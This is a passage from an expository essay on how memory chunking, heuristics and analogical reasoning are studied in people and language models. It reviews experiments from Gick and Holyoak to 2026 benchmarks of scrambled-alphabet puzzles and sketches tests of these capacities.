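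Training can produce such units inside a network. In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict the next letter in sequences where ABCD kept appearing among other letters. Matching patterns of activity appeared inside the networks whenever ABCD did. When the researchers swapped one stage of the pattern for another, the predicted letter changed accordingly, so the networks were using these patterns to make predictions. The patterns formed over many rounds of training. The experiment does not show whether a finished model can form a new unit while working on a task, or whether doing so would save memory.

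A summary also saves space, but by leaving out details. "Eighteen binary digits, half of them ones" is shorter than the original sequence, but no one could recover the sequence from it, whereas anyone who knows the code can recover every digit from 504716. A set of notes may contain both summaries and chunks, so a test of chunking should require exact details.

A system with enough memory can store every item separately, without chunking. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. All the models repeated lists of up to 20 digits perfectly, while people averaged 6.88 digits. A standard memory test therefore can't show whether these models can chunk, because they can pass it without chunking.

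### A test for AI systems

To test a model for chunking, the tester has to limit its memory. Wang and colleagues did this with a store of four entries, based on an estimate that people can hold about four chunks. The model reads the material, writes to the store and then answers from the store alone. This brought the models' scores much closer to people's on digit lists, but on factual questions it made no difference to how closely Claude Opus 4.6 matched people. Each entry is free text, so a model can put a long passage in one entry without finding any pattern in it. A test of chunking should therefore also limit the total length of the entries.

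Suppose the tester invents four patterns of six letters, such as KQVDXB, using only eight consonants so that no ordinary words appear. Each pattern occurs five times, in mixed order, making a sequence of 120 letters. The model may keep 60 characters of notes, using the eight consonants and the ten digits, and must then reproduce the sequence from the notes alone. Copying it out would take twice the space available. If the model gives each pattern a one-digit name, the four definitions take 28 characters and the sequence of names takes 20, for a total of 48. The definitions have to count towards the limit, or the model could store the whole sequence in them. The characters are restricted because with a larger alphabet the model could pack two letters into each character, much as Smith packed three binary digits into one, and so shorten any sequence, patterned or not.

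The control uses the same 120 letters in random order. Mathy, Chekaf and Cowan (2018), in *Simple and Complex Working Memory Tasks Allow Similar Benefits of Information Compression*, made a similar comparison by asking 94 students to remember lists of coloured shapes. Some lists followed a simple rule, such as all blue with squares before triangles, while in others the colours, shapes and sizes changed without one. The researchers expected that making students check sums between the shapes would stop them from chunking. The sums lowered scores overall, but students still benefited from the patterns about as much as they did without the sums. Distracting the system therefore can't replace scrambling the material as a control.

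The tester should also run both sequences with no limit on the notes. If the model still fails, the problem may be an auxiliary demand, such as copying or following the format. If it does much better on patterned sequences than on scrambled ones, but only when space for notes is limited, chunking is a good explanation. Adding a few unpatterned letters after the patterns would allow the same check that Norris and colleagues used, since compressing the patterns should leave more room for those letters.

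The last stage tests reuse. The model keeps its definitions and receives new sequences, first with the same patterns in a different order and then with new patterns. A model that has formed usable units will need only 20 more characters for each sequence of old patterns, but it will have to write new definitions for the new patterns. If the model is allowed to run code, it could use a standard compression program, and the result would describe the model and its tools together.

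### Astra's notes and tools

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has shown something close to chunking in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model wrote notes to itself in its own compact notation. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing two coloured mechanisms in order. Another note, "14+=(59,11)", recorded the screen position of the control for a particular operation. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but found Astra's more precise and dense.

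The notes show that Astra can choose what to record about a new situation and express it briefly in a form it can act on. They are weaker evidence of chunking, because most of the published examples are abbreviations in which each part still stands for one object or action. The evidence would be clearer if Astra had named the whole three-step plan and then used the name in later plans. The style also resembles algebra and computer code, which are common in training data, so Astra may have adapted a familiar notation. Nobody knows how much the notation helped, because there was no comparison with games whose patterns had been scrambled. At the same reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% when it relied on its visible notes and 98.6% when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, which suggests that the notes left out things it needed.

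The tools Astra built are closer to Soar's kind of chunk. In a different harness, where it could run code, Astra wrote a separate set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it began with a program for finding routes, then wrote others to add the rules of combat and the patrols' movements. Once it has such a program, the model can carry out many steps with a single command instead of reasoning through them again. A collection of programs or procedures that an agent stores for later use is often called a skill library.

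Astra's libraries were specific to one game, so they are evidence of reuse within a game but not between games. To test reuse between games, a researcher could let the model carry its programs into a new game that shares some rules, and compare its results with those from an empty library and from an equally large library of irrelevant programs. The irrelevant library would measure the problem that Minton identified, which is that a model with hundreds of stored programs has to spend time finding the right one and may do better by writing a new one.

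## Heuristics, or rules of thumb that save effort

A shopper who joins the shortest queue is using a heuristic, a rule that ignores some information or options to save effort and usually works well enough. The shortest queue isn't always the fastest, but inspecting every trolley would take more time than it saved.

In computer science, a heuristic is often an estimate that guides a search. The route-finding algorithm A* (pronounced "A star") gives each unfinished route a score:

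score = distance covered so far + estimated distance remaining

The estimate can be the straight-line distance to the destination. Suppose one route has covered 30 kilometres and has 80 left in a straight line, while another has covered 50 and has 40 left. Their scores are 110 and 90, so A* extends the second route first. If that route arrives after 105 kilometres, A* can drop the first one unexplored, because no road is shorter than a straight line and the first route must therefore take at least 110. As long as the estimate never exceeds the true distance, A* finds the shortest route without searching the whole map. (Subgoals can cut the search further.)

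In psychology, a heuristic is usually a rule of judgment that ignores some information, and it has no such guarantee. The rest of this section is about this kind of heuristic.

### Simon, Kahneman and Gigerenzer

In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that people rarely have the time or knowledge to find the best option, so they take the first one that is good enough. He called this satisficing. For example, someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5 may find that the second always pays more than that, and take it without looking at the other five. Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the limits of the mind as one blade and the structure of the environment as the other.

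Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied the errors that heuristics cause. In their best-known problem, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice. Most judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people estimate probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist. They accepted that such heuristics are generally useful, but assessed answers by the laws of probability.

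Gerd Gigerenzer objected to both the standard and the choice of problems. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) argues that people are given all the relevant information in laboratory problems like Linda's, but in real life they must search for it, and it is often incomplete and redundant. This makes calculating exact probabilities impractical. Gigerenzer and Goldstein therefore asked how accurate a simple rule would be in a real environment.

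### Two cities and three cues

Their rule, take-the-best, decides which of two cities has more inhabitants:

1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose it.
2. If you have heard of both, look up the most reliable cue.
3. If only one city is known to have that feature, choose it and stop.
4. Otherwise try the next cue, and guess if none are left.

A cue's validity is how often the city with the feature is the larger one when only one of the two has it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculated the validities below for large German cities, but the two cities compared here are invented.

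| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football team in the top league | 87% | Yes | No |
| Station on the Intercity line | 78% | No | Yes |
| University | 71% | No | Yes |

Take-the-best stops at the football team and chooses A. Counting the cues gives B, by two to one. If the cues' errors are independent, we can multiply their odds. The football team favours A by 87 to 13, or 6.7 to 1, while the station and university together favour B by about 8.7 to 1, so B is slightly more likely to be larger. But if the football cue had a validity of 95%, it would favour A by 19 to 1, and A would be the better choice. Which rule is better depends on how much more valid the best cue is than the others.

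Pairs like this one show which rule a person is using. If A had all three features and B had none, every sensible rule would choose A, so the answer wouldn't help identify the rule. Someone who chooses B in the pair above may be counting cues or weighting them. A second pair, in which one city has only the football team and the other has only the university, can separate these two possibilities. A person who counts has to guess, while a person who weights the cues will consistently choose the city with the team.

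Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with five methods that combine all the known cues, using the 83 largest German cities and simulated people with different amounts of knowledge. Take-the-best was right on 65.8% of pairs on average. Multiple regression, a statistical method that fits a weight to each cue, was right on 65.7%, and counting on 65.6%. Take-the-best looked up less than a third of the available facts.

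This is good evidence that a rule can ignore most of the information without losing accuracy. It is weaker evidence for take-the-best in particular, because a version that tried the cues in random order still got 64.7%. The simulated people also started with the correct ranking of cues, which real people have to learn.

### Counting the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, offer a way to join the two research programmes. They define the best heuristic as the one with the highest value of

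expected quality of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort

among those that a person's brain can carry out. This can explain why a sensible rule produces systematic errors. For example, people who estimate a number often start from a first guess and adjust it too little, which Kahneman and Tversky called anchoring. If each further adjustment takes as long as the last but improves the estimate less, it can be best to stop early, even though the answer will then be biased towards the first guess. People can also think too much by this standard. When they judge which way dots on a screen are moving, they collect more evidence than would earn them the most reward.

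Nobody can directly observe how much effort thinking takes. When a prediction fails, the researcher may revise the assumed effort, and with enough freedom can make almost any error look optimal. Predictions made in advance are more convincing. Lieder and Griffiths describe a computer search for the best strategy in low-stakes gambles where one outcome is much more probable than the rest. The search found a rule that psychologists had not described before, which is to check only the payoffs for the most probable outcome and choose the first option whose payoff is high enough. A later experiment found that people use this rule in such gambles.

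### Choosing the rule

A few lines of code can carry out take-the-best, but they would keep using it even where counting works better. Tests should therefore measure whether a system can choose a suitable rule.

*Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) simulated ten rules for choosing between options with several attributes. The most thorough rule multiplied each attribute's value by its importance and added the results. When a few attributes mattered far more than the rest, choosing the best option on the most important attribute achieved 90% of the thorough rule's advantage over random choice, with about 40% of the effort. When importance was more even, adding the values without weights did well instead. No simple rule did well in every condition. Under a severe limit on the number of steps, the thorough rule lost up to 80% of its advantage because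 it ran out of steps before it had looked at every option.

Payne and colleagues then watched 16 students choose between gambles whose payoffs and probabilities were hidden in boxes on a screen. With a 15-second limit, the students opened 17 boxes on average instead of 35, and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They also spent a slightly larger share of their time on the most probable outcome. They shifted slightly from evaluating one gamble at a time towards comparing all the gambles on one outcome, but this change fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Ten other students, who had 25 seconds, sped up without a clear change of strategy.

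Payne and colleagues suggest that people who are short of time first speed up, then look at less information, and change their strategy only when that isn't enough. This order is plausible, but it comes from comparing two small groups. The evidence that people switch rules to suit the problem is stronger. When one outcome was much more probable than the others, the same students compared gambles outcome by outcome far more often, with or without a time limit.

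Choosing a rule can be harder than following it. In a simulated stock market, take-the-best paid slightly more than combining the cues, and 60% of people used it. Only 26% used it when they also had to count the nines in a stream of digits, even though take-the-best is the simpler rule.

### A test of rule choice

A test can vary both the reliability of the cues and the cost of looking at them. Suppose three cues each point to one of two options, a right answer earns 100 points, and the subject pays for every cue it uncovers. The subject can follow the most reliable cue alone, or uncover cues until two agree. If the cues err independently, the average earnings are:

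| Reliability of the cues | Cost per cue | Best cue alone | Two that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 60%, 60% | 1 point | 94.0 | 79.2 |
| 95%, 60%, 60% | 10 points | 85.0 | 57.5 |
| 70%, 70%, 70% | 1 point | 69.0 | 76.0 |
| 70%, 70%, 70% | 10 points | 60.0 | 54.2 |

A subject that always follows one cue uses the better rule in three of the four conditions, so the tester should report each condition separately and check whether the subject switches rules in the third. The last condition also matters, because equal reliability favours checking more cues while the high price favours checking fewer. People can choose badly when considerations conflict. In *When time is money*, an experiment in which delay reduced the payoff, people told to emphasise accuracy earned less than people told to save effort.

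As a control, the tester can tell the subject which rule to use and check that it can carry it out. The tester can also change the reliabilities halfway through, without announcing it, to see whether the subject learns from feedback. People who have settled into one rule often keep using it after it stops working well.

### Shortcuts and partial rules

The unannounced change also helps to separate a good heuristic from a shortcut, such as the rule that any block sticking out more than 5 centimetres falls. Researchers call picking up such a rule in training shortcut learning. For example, an image classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them and then miss a cow on a beach. A heuristic also relies on a cue that can fail. The football cue would be useless in a country where villages have top-league teams. The change helps to show whether the system stops relying on a cue when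 it becomes unreliable.

Early tests of language models often found this kind of fragility. In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, problems from cognitive psychology. It did as well as people or better on many written problems, and it made the same error people make about Linda. But small changes in wording could cause serious mistakes, which suggests that some of its answers, both right and wrong, came from familiar text. GPT-3 is far behind present systems, so these results are now mainly useful for designing tests.

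*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models answer short arithmetic problems in one step, and describes their method as a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, one artificial neuron in Llama3-8B became active because the answer lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of every number in that range. Other neurons responded to other patterns, such as the remainder after division by some number. Each rule was too crude to give the answer alone, but together they favoured 158. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

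Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama-3 models used a shared core of heuristic neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, word problems or computer code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The models therefore seem to use a shared mechanism to produce answers across formats, though the copied activity may simply have contained the right answer.

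Models may not rely on partial rules alone to add. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence for both heuristics and more orderly digit-by-digit procedures, and treats the question as open. Either mechanism could support the capacity to add if it also worked on unfamiliar cases, but *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites models that handled ordinary addition well and did poorly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits. In these experiments models answered in one step, whereas current models can write out their working or run a calculator.

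### How long reasoning models think

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, need a way to determine when to stop. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy changed as six open models from 2025 reasoned for longer. They cut each piece of reasoning off at many points and had the model answer 16 times from each point. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning came after accuracy first peaked, and by the end accuracy was 9 percentage points below that peak. The drop is probably overstated, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high.

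Extra reasoning can be wasteful without being harmful. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, which only adds length, from harmful overthinking, in which a model reaches the right answer and then abandons it. Guan and colleagues found that on a set of competition mathematics problems, 79% of the reasoning came after accuracy peaked, but it lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. On a set of graduate-level science questions, only 61% came after the peak, but accuracy fell by 17 points.

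Models can also give up on a good idea too soon, which researchers call underthinking. Their reasoning can still be long. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. A test therefore needs both easy and hard questions. Otherwise, a model could do well by always thinking briefly or always thinking at length. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a benchmark built this way, with simple questions from 72 domains and 11 difficult reasoning tasks.

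Difficulty alone is a poor guide to how long a model should think. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that when models answered questions about what other people believe, extra reasoning made no significant difference on the simpler tests and hurt performance on the more complex ones. Guan and colleagues found that the share of reasoning after the peak differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two attempts by the same model at the same question. A limit set in advance will therefore be too long for some attempts and too short for others, so to control its effort well, a model has to judge its progress as it goes.

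## Analogical reasoning

Analogical reasoning is the capacity to match the relations in a familiar situation, the source, with those in a new one, the target, and to use the match to reach a conclusion about the target. For example, a student who hears that electric current flows through a wire as water flows through a pipe may guess that a thinner wire carries less current. The guess is right at a fixed voltage because a narrower path lets less through in both cases, even though wires and pipes differ in other ways.

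Analogical reasoning involves recognizing that the same relationships hold in two cases, even if the things involved don't look alike. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) compares a battery to a reservoir. Both store energy and release it to drive something else, and the analogy is no better if both are cylindrical. Likewise, "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400" is as good an analogy as "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4", even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

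### From the solar system to the atom

Gentner's theory separates attributes, which describe one object ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which connect two or more ("the planet revolves around the sun"). Higher-order relations, such as causation, connect other relations. To interpret "the hydrogen atom is like the solar system", a person pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. They then drop the attributes and try to keep the relations, preferring those that belong to a connected system. Gentner calls this preference the systematicity principle.

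| In the solar system | Carried over to the atom? |
|---|---|
| The sun is yellow | No, because it is an attribute |
| The sun is hotter than the planet | No, because it is not connected to the other relations |
| The sun is more massive than the planet | Yes |
| The sun attracts the planet | Yes |
| The attraction causes the planet to revolve around the sun | Yes, and it ties the others together |

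"Hotter than" and "more massive than" have the same grammatical form, so form alone can't explain why people keep only one of them. The physics shows what connects the relations they keep:

force = G × mass of sun × mass of planet ÷ distance²

In the formula for gravitational force, G is a constant. The force on each body also equals that body's mass times its acceleration, so the lighter body accelerates more, which is why the planet goes round the sun and not the reverse. In the atom, the two electric charges replace the two masses in the force formula, and the rest of the reasoning is the same. Temperature appears in neither case. Gentner assumes only that people have some sense that mass, force and motion depend on one another, not that they know the equations.

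The match becomes useful when the source contains something the target lacks. Suppose a student knows that the nucleus is heavier than the electron and attracts it, but not how the electron moves. In the solar system, those same relations are connected to the planets revolving around the sun, so the student can infer that the electron revolves around the nucleus. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, calls this a candidate inference. It still needs checking, and physicists no longer think that electrons follow orbits as planets do.

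### Building the description

Gentner's rules apply to situations that someone has already described as objects and relations. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has long argued that building the right description is the hard part, and that people do it while they look for a match, not beforehand. He devised letter-string puzzles to study this, such as "If a b c becomes a b d, what does m r r j j j become?"

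One answer is m r r k k k, which replaces each letter in the last group with the next letter of the alphabet. But m, r and j are not in alphabetical order, so this answer ignores the way a, b and c follow one another. The group lengths do follow one another, as one, two and three, and increasing the last length by one gives m r r j j j j. The mapping is easy once someone thinks to describe the string by its group lengths.

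The two views are compatible, since a person could revise a description and then map it by Gentner's rules, but they have different implications for tests. A test that presents tidy lists of objects and relations measures mapping but not the ability to form the descriptions, which Hofstadter considers the hardest part.

### The radiation problem

A person also has to think of a source. Novick and Holyoak (1991) list three processes in solving problems by analogy: retrieving a source from memory, mapping it onto the target, and learning something from the comparison. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) provides the best-known evidence that people can fail to retrieve a source that they are able to map.

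They gave students a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour will also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays will harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The many roads to it are all mined, and a large force would set off the mines. The general sends small groups down different roads, and they arrive together. The table combines results from three of the experiments and counts incomplete versions of the solution.

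| What the students received | Students | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| Story they could reread, with a hint to use it | 47 | 76% |
| Story memorised on its own, no hint | 17 | 41% |
| The same students, after a hint | 17 | 76% |
| Story memorised with two unrelated ones, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| Story memorised with two unrelated ones, with a hint | 12 | 92% |

The hint was only that an earlier story might help. In the last two rows, it raised success from 20% to 92%, although both groups had remembered about the same amount of the general's story. The students without the hint therefore had the source in memory and could probably have mapped it, but most did not think of it. Even 20% may overstate how many used the story unprompted, because two of the three successful students gave incomplete solutions and reported that they had not considered the stories. The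 groups were small, so the apparent harm from adding unrelated stories (20% success rather than 41%) could be due to chance, but the effect of the hint is too large for chance to explain.

Gick and Holyoak also tested how much of the source story has to match. In another version, the general divides his army in the same way, but for a parade that the whole country can see. With a hint, 49% of students who read this version solved the radiation problem, compared with 76% of those who read the attack version. Students therefore drew on the problem that the division solved as well as the idea of dividing something up.

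The match is imperfect even for the attack, which supports Hofstadter's point about descriptions. The mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays would destroy the healthy tissue, so the army and the rays have different roles here. The two cases match under a more general description, in which a direct attack at full strength is impossible.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) tried the same problem on GPT-3 in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Without a story, the model proposed injecting a radioactive source into the tumour. After the general's story, it proposed converging rays and could explain which parts of the two situations corresponded. When two unrelated stories accompanied the general's, it proposed the injection again, until the researchers prompted it to consider the stories. This resembles the students' results, but it was an informal trial of one model. The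 problem is famous and was probably in GPT-3's training data, though simple recall doesn't explain why the model needed the story.

After mapping one situation onto another, a system must still use the mapping to find a workable solution. In another trial, GPT-3 read about a genie who moved jewels between bottles, then had to work out how to move gumballs into a bowl that was out of reach. It listed the main correspondences correctly but proposed methods that made no mechanical sense. Webb and colleagues attribute the failure to its poor grasp of physical objects.

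### The letter-string dispute

Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 a large set of letter-string puzzles, along with number grids, word analogies and stories. The letter puzzles used six kinds of change, such as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, removing a repeated letter or sorting the string. GPT-3 did better overall than 57 university students. The types of puzzle that were harder for the students also tended to be harder for GPT-3, with a correlation of 0.7 between their accuracies. Webb and colleagues concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model without any training for it, but acknowledged that students were clearly better at matching stories by cause and effect.

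De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) replicated the number-grid effects with an openly available model, Mixtral-8x7B, so the effects are not unique to GPT-3. The debate since then has been about how to interpret them.

Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 failed simple variants of the letter puzzles, while people still did well. One variant used a scrambled alphabet, which makes memorised sequences such as "i j k l m" useless but leaves the relation "next letter" intact.

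| | Alphabet | Example | Puzzle | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary item | a b c d e f g ... | a b c d → a b c e | i j k l → ? | i j k m |
| Altered item | x y l k w b f z t n (ten more letters) p d i c s e | b f z t → b f z n | p d i c → ? | p d i s |

In the altered item's scrambled alphabet, n comes after t, just as s comes after c. *Reasoning or Reciting* (2023) calls tasks of this kind counterfactual because they depart from the usual conditions. A solver with a general procedure should do about as well on the altered version as on the original.

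Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, made the comparison more systematic. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and tested 136 people and three OpenAI models. Averaged over all versions, people solved 75% of the puzzles, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 45% for GPT-4 and 35% for GPT-3.5. People did about equally well with every alphabet. The models did worse when letters were moved, and much worse with symbols. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) similarly reports that children and adults carried their solutions over to unfamiliar domains, while the language models did not.

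The people in this experiment also outscored Webb and colleagues' students on the ordinary puzzles, so whether GPT-3 "beats humans" depends partly on which humans take the test. The drop in the models' scores is better evidence, because it comes from comparing each model with itself.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that scrambled alphabets add an auxiliary demand. They argued that to solve the altered item, a model must work out each letter's position in the list, which requires counting, and that language models of the time counted badly. They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run code. In the item above, code can convert b f z t → b f z n to 6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10, and p d i c to 21 22 23 24. The answer is then 21 22 23 25, which is p d i s because the 25th letter is s.

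GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the puzzles without code. With code, it did about as well as people. The version that could run code scored 22.5% when told not to run any, so the improvement came from running code. The model converted letters to numbers without being told to. Webb and colleagues point out that this turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, the kind of redescription that Hofstadter's puzzles were meant to test.

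Lewis and Mitchell responded in a longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They argue that the puzzles don't require counting, because a solver needs to know only that n comes after t and s after c, not that c is the 24th letter. They had also tested whether models could do this, and GPT-4 was almost always right when asked which letter came next or before in an altered alphabet. In Webb and colleagues' own check, however, GPT-4 correctly stated how many places apart two letters were only 10.8% of the time. These results conflict less than they seem to, because finding a neighbour in a list is easier than giving a distance as a number, and Webb and colleagues' alphabet was more thoroughly scrambled than most of Lewis and Mitchell's. Half of Webb and colleagues' puzzles also involved steps of two letters, for which knowing the next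 letter is not enough.

The reply shows that GPT-4 could often find the rule behind an altered item, since code that looks up positions does not choose the rule. But Lewis and Mitchell's results show that GPT-4 could not solve these puzzles reliably by itself. Their case is stronger for a different puzzle, which needs no alphabet. The solver fills in a blank in a three-by-three grid of digits that follow a pattern. Webb and colleagues had always put the blank in the bottom right corner. When Lewis and Mitchell put it elsewhere, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions of a simple grid, so it had not misread the layout.

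Bad counting does not explain that fall well. The corner may have been easier because it comes last in reading order, so a model trained to continue text can treat the answer as the next item. This would be another auxiliary demand, but it would also mean that the original score depended on a convenient layout. However, the gap between people and models was much smaller on harder letter puzzles. When the target also differed from the source in another way, such as having its letters reversed, people solved 36% and GPT-4 27%.

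### Scrambled alphabets in 2026

The models in that dispute are now old. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five newer models on Webb and colleagues' scrambled-alphabet puzzles. Each model answered 600 puzzles based on neighbouring letters and 600 based on letters two places apart.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
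|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models beat the 51.5% that people in Webb and colleagues' experiment averaged on the harder set, and GPT-5.4 made hardly any mistakes. Long and colleagues don't mention giving the models a code tool. The best language models can therefore now handle a scrambled alphabet, although weaker ones still do worse with it. GPT-5.4's performance also depended on its effort setting, and at the low setting it solved 89.3% of the easier set.

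The averages hide large differences between kinds of puzzle. With letters two places apart, Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of puzzles that required replacing an out-of-place letter, but about 75% of puzzles of the other five kinds. Kimi-K3 solved 48% of these repair puzzles and about 93% of the rest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst at sorting, with 30%. Lewis and Mitchell noted that repairing and sorting were also the puzzles on which code helped GPT-4 least. Both require checking the order of a whole string, not just moving one letter along. A low score could mean either that the model failed to find the rule or that it made a mistake in applying it.

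All 1,200 puzzles used the same scrambled alphabet, which has been public since 2023. GPT-5.4's training data may have included it, and testing the model on a newly scrambled alphabet would be a simple way to check. The puzzles were also the simplest kind, in which source and target differ only in their letters. Near-perfect scores on them are good evidence of mapping in a small, tidy domain, but little evidence of whether a model can find a distant source or redescribe a messy situation.

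### Whether the intended rule produced the answer

Letter puzzles have more than one defensible answer. Someone who gives p d i n for the altered item may have followed the rule "replace the last letter with n", which also fits the example. In samples of wrong answers, Lewis and Mitchell found that 39% of people's errors followed an alternative rule like this, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. For GPT-4 with code, Webb and colleagues put the figure at 38%. Counting only the expected answer as correct therefore excludes some answers that follow a valid rule, more often for people than for the early models.

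A model can also get the right answer by using the wrong rule. In "glove is to hand as sock is to what?", the word "sock" alone suggests "foot". *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which language models did about as well on such items as children aged 7 to 12, but largely by choosing words associated with the third term. A tester can check for this by deleting "glove is to hand" and asking again; if the model still answers "foot", the item wasn't testing analogy.

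ConceptARC, a benchmark that Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published in 2023, tests analogical reasoning with coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles come in groups, each built around one concept, such as inside and outside. A solver that has the concept should succeed across the whole group, unlike one that has only found a trick for a single puzzle. People did far better than GPT-4 and the best specialised programs of the time.

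Accuracy has since become less informative. In 2025 Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues asked newer reasoning models to state the rule behind each answer. When the grids came as text, some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules captured the intended concept much less often. For example, if the intended rule is to keep the shape inside the box, and that shape is always the smallest, a model might instead keep the smallest shape. When the grids came as images, accuracy fell sharply, but many of the stated rules were right and the models failed to apply them. Accuracy alone would therefore overrate the models' grasp of the concepts with text and underrate it with images. A model may not have used the rule it states, so the best follow-up is a new grid where the two rules give different answers, such as one with the smallest shape outside the box.

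### A test that separates finding from mapping

Gentner's distinction between attributes and relations suggests a test with four kinds of source, in which surface similarity and relational similarity vary independently. Suppose the target problem involves a farm with 20 water pumps on one circuit. Each pump draws extra power for a few seconds as it starts, so the circuit overloads when the pumps start together. The pumps must all start at the same moment, and the wiring already carries as much as it safely can. One solution is a battery that charges beforehand and supplies the surge. Another is a device that starts each pump more gently.

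| | Same relations as the target | Different relations |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar surface** | A farm's milking machines overload their circuit as they start, so the farmer adds a battery that charges overnight | A farm's fuse is too weak for even one pump, so the farmer fits a stronger fuse |
| **Different surface** | A bakery can't bake fast enough for the morning rush, so the baker freezes loaves the evening before | A tailor's colours run in the wash, so the tailor changes the dye |

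The target problem needs more than one good solution because a strong model may solve it with or without a source story. The tester can then measure whether the bakery story makes models choose the battery more often. A model that recommends a stronger fuse after reading the fuse story has copied a solution from a situation that only looks similar, and that advice is dangerous here.

The wording of the stories needs as much care as their content. Lewis and Mitchell noticed that in a well-known set of story analogies, the correct story often matched the source story sentence by sentence. When they rewrote the correct stories to remove this clue, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%, though with only 18 stories, GPT-4's larger drop may be due to chance. GPT-4 also chose correctly every time when the right story came first, but only 72% of the time when it came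 second. Tests that ask a model to choose between stories should therefore present them in both orders.

To measure retrieval, the tester can put one of the four stories in an archive with 200 unrelated ones and let the model search it. The tester first gives the model the target problem without suggesting that the archive is relevant, then tells it that one of the stories may help, and finally gives it the story. Runs with only unrelated stories in the archive provide a baseline. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) used the first two stages with people, reasoning that they must both notice and apply an analogy to succeed before a hint, but need only apply it afterwards. The third stage is useful for a large archive, where a model might act on the hint and still not find the story.

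Gick and Holyoak's results can be scored by subtracting the 8% of students who solved the problem without the story. This leaves a gain of 12 percentage points from the story alone and 84 from the story with a hint. Roughly one in seven of the students who could use the story therefore thought of it unprompted, although the baseline comes from a separate experiment. Scoring students only after the hint would not show how few thought of the story themselves.

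Two further checks help explain a failure in the third stage. The tester can ask the model to list the correspondences, which here are that customers match pumps, the oven matches the circuit, and frozen loaves match stored charge. The tester can also ask, without any story, whether a battery would solve the problem. A model that fails the second check lacks knowledge of batteries, much as GPT-3 lacked knowledge of gumballs and tubes. If a model passes both checks and uses the bakery story whenever the tester supplies it, but searches the archive only for "pump" and "fuse", its weakness is in retrieval.

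## Transfer learning

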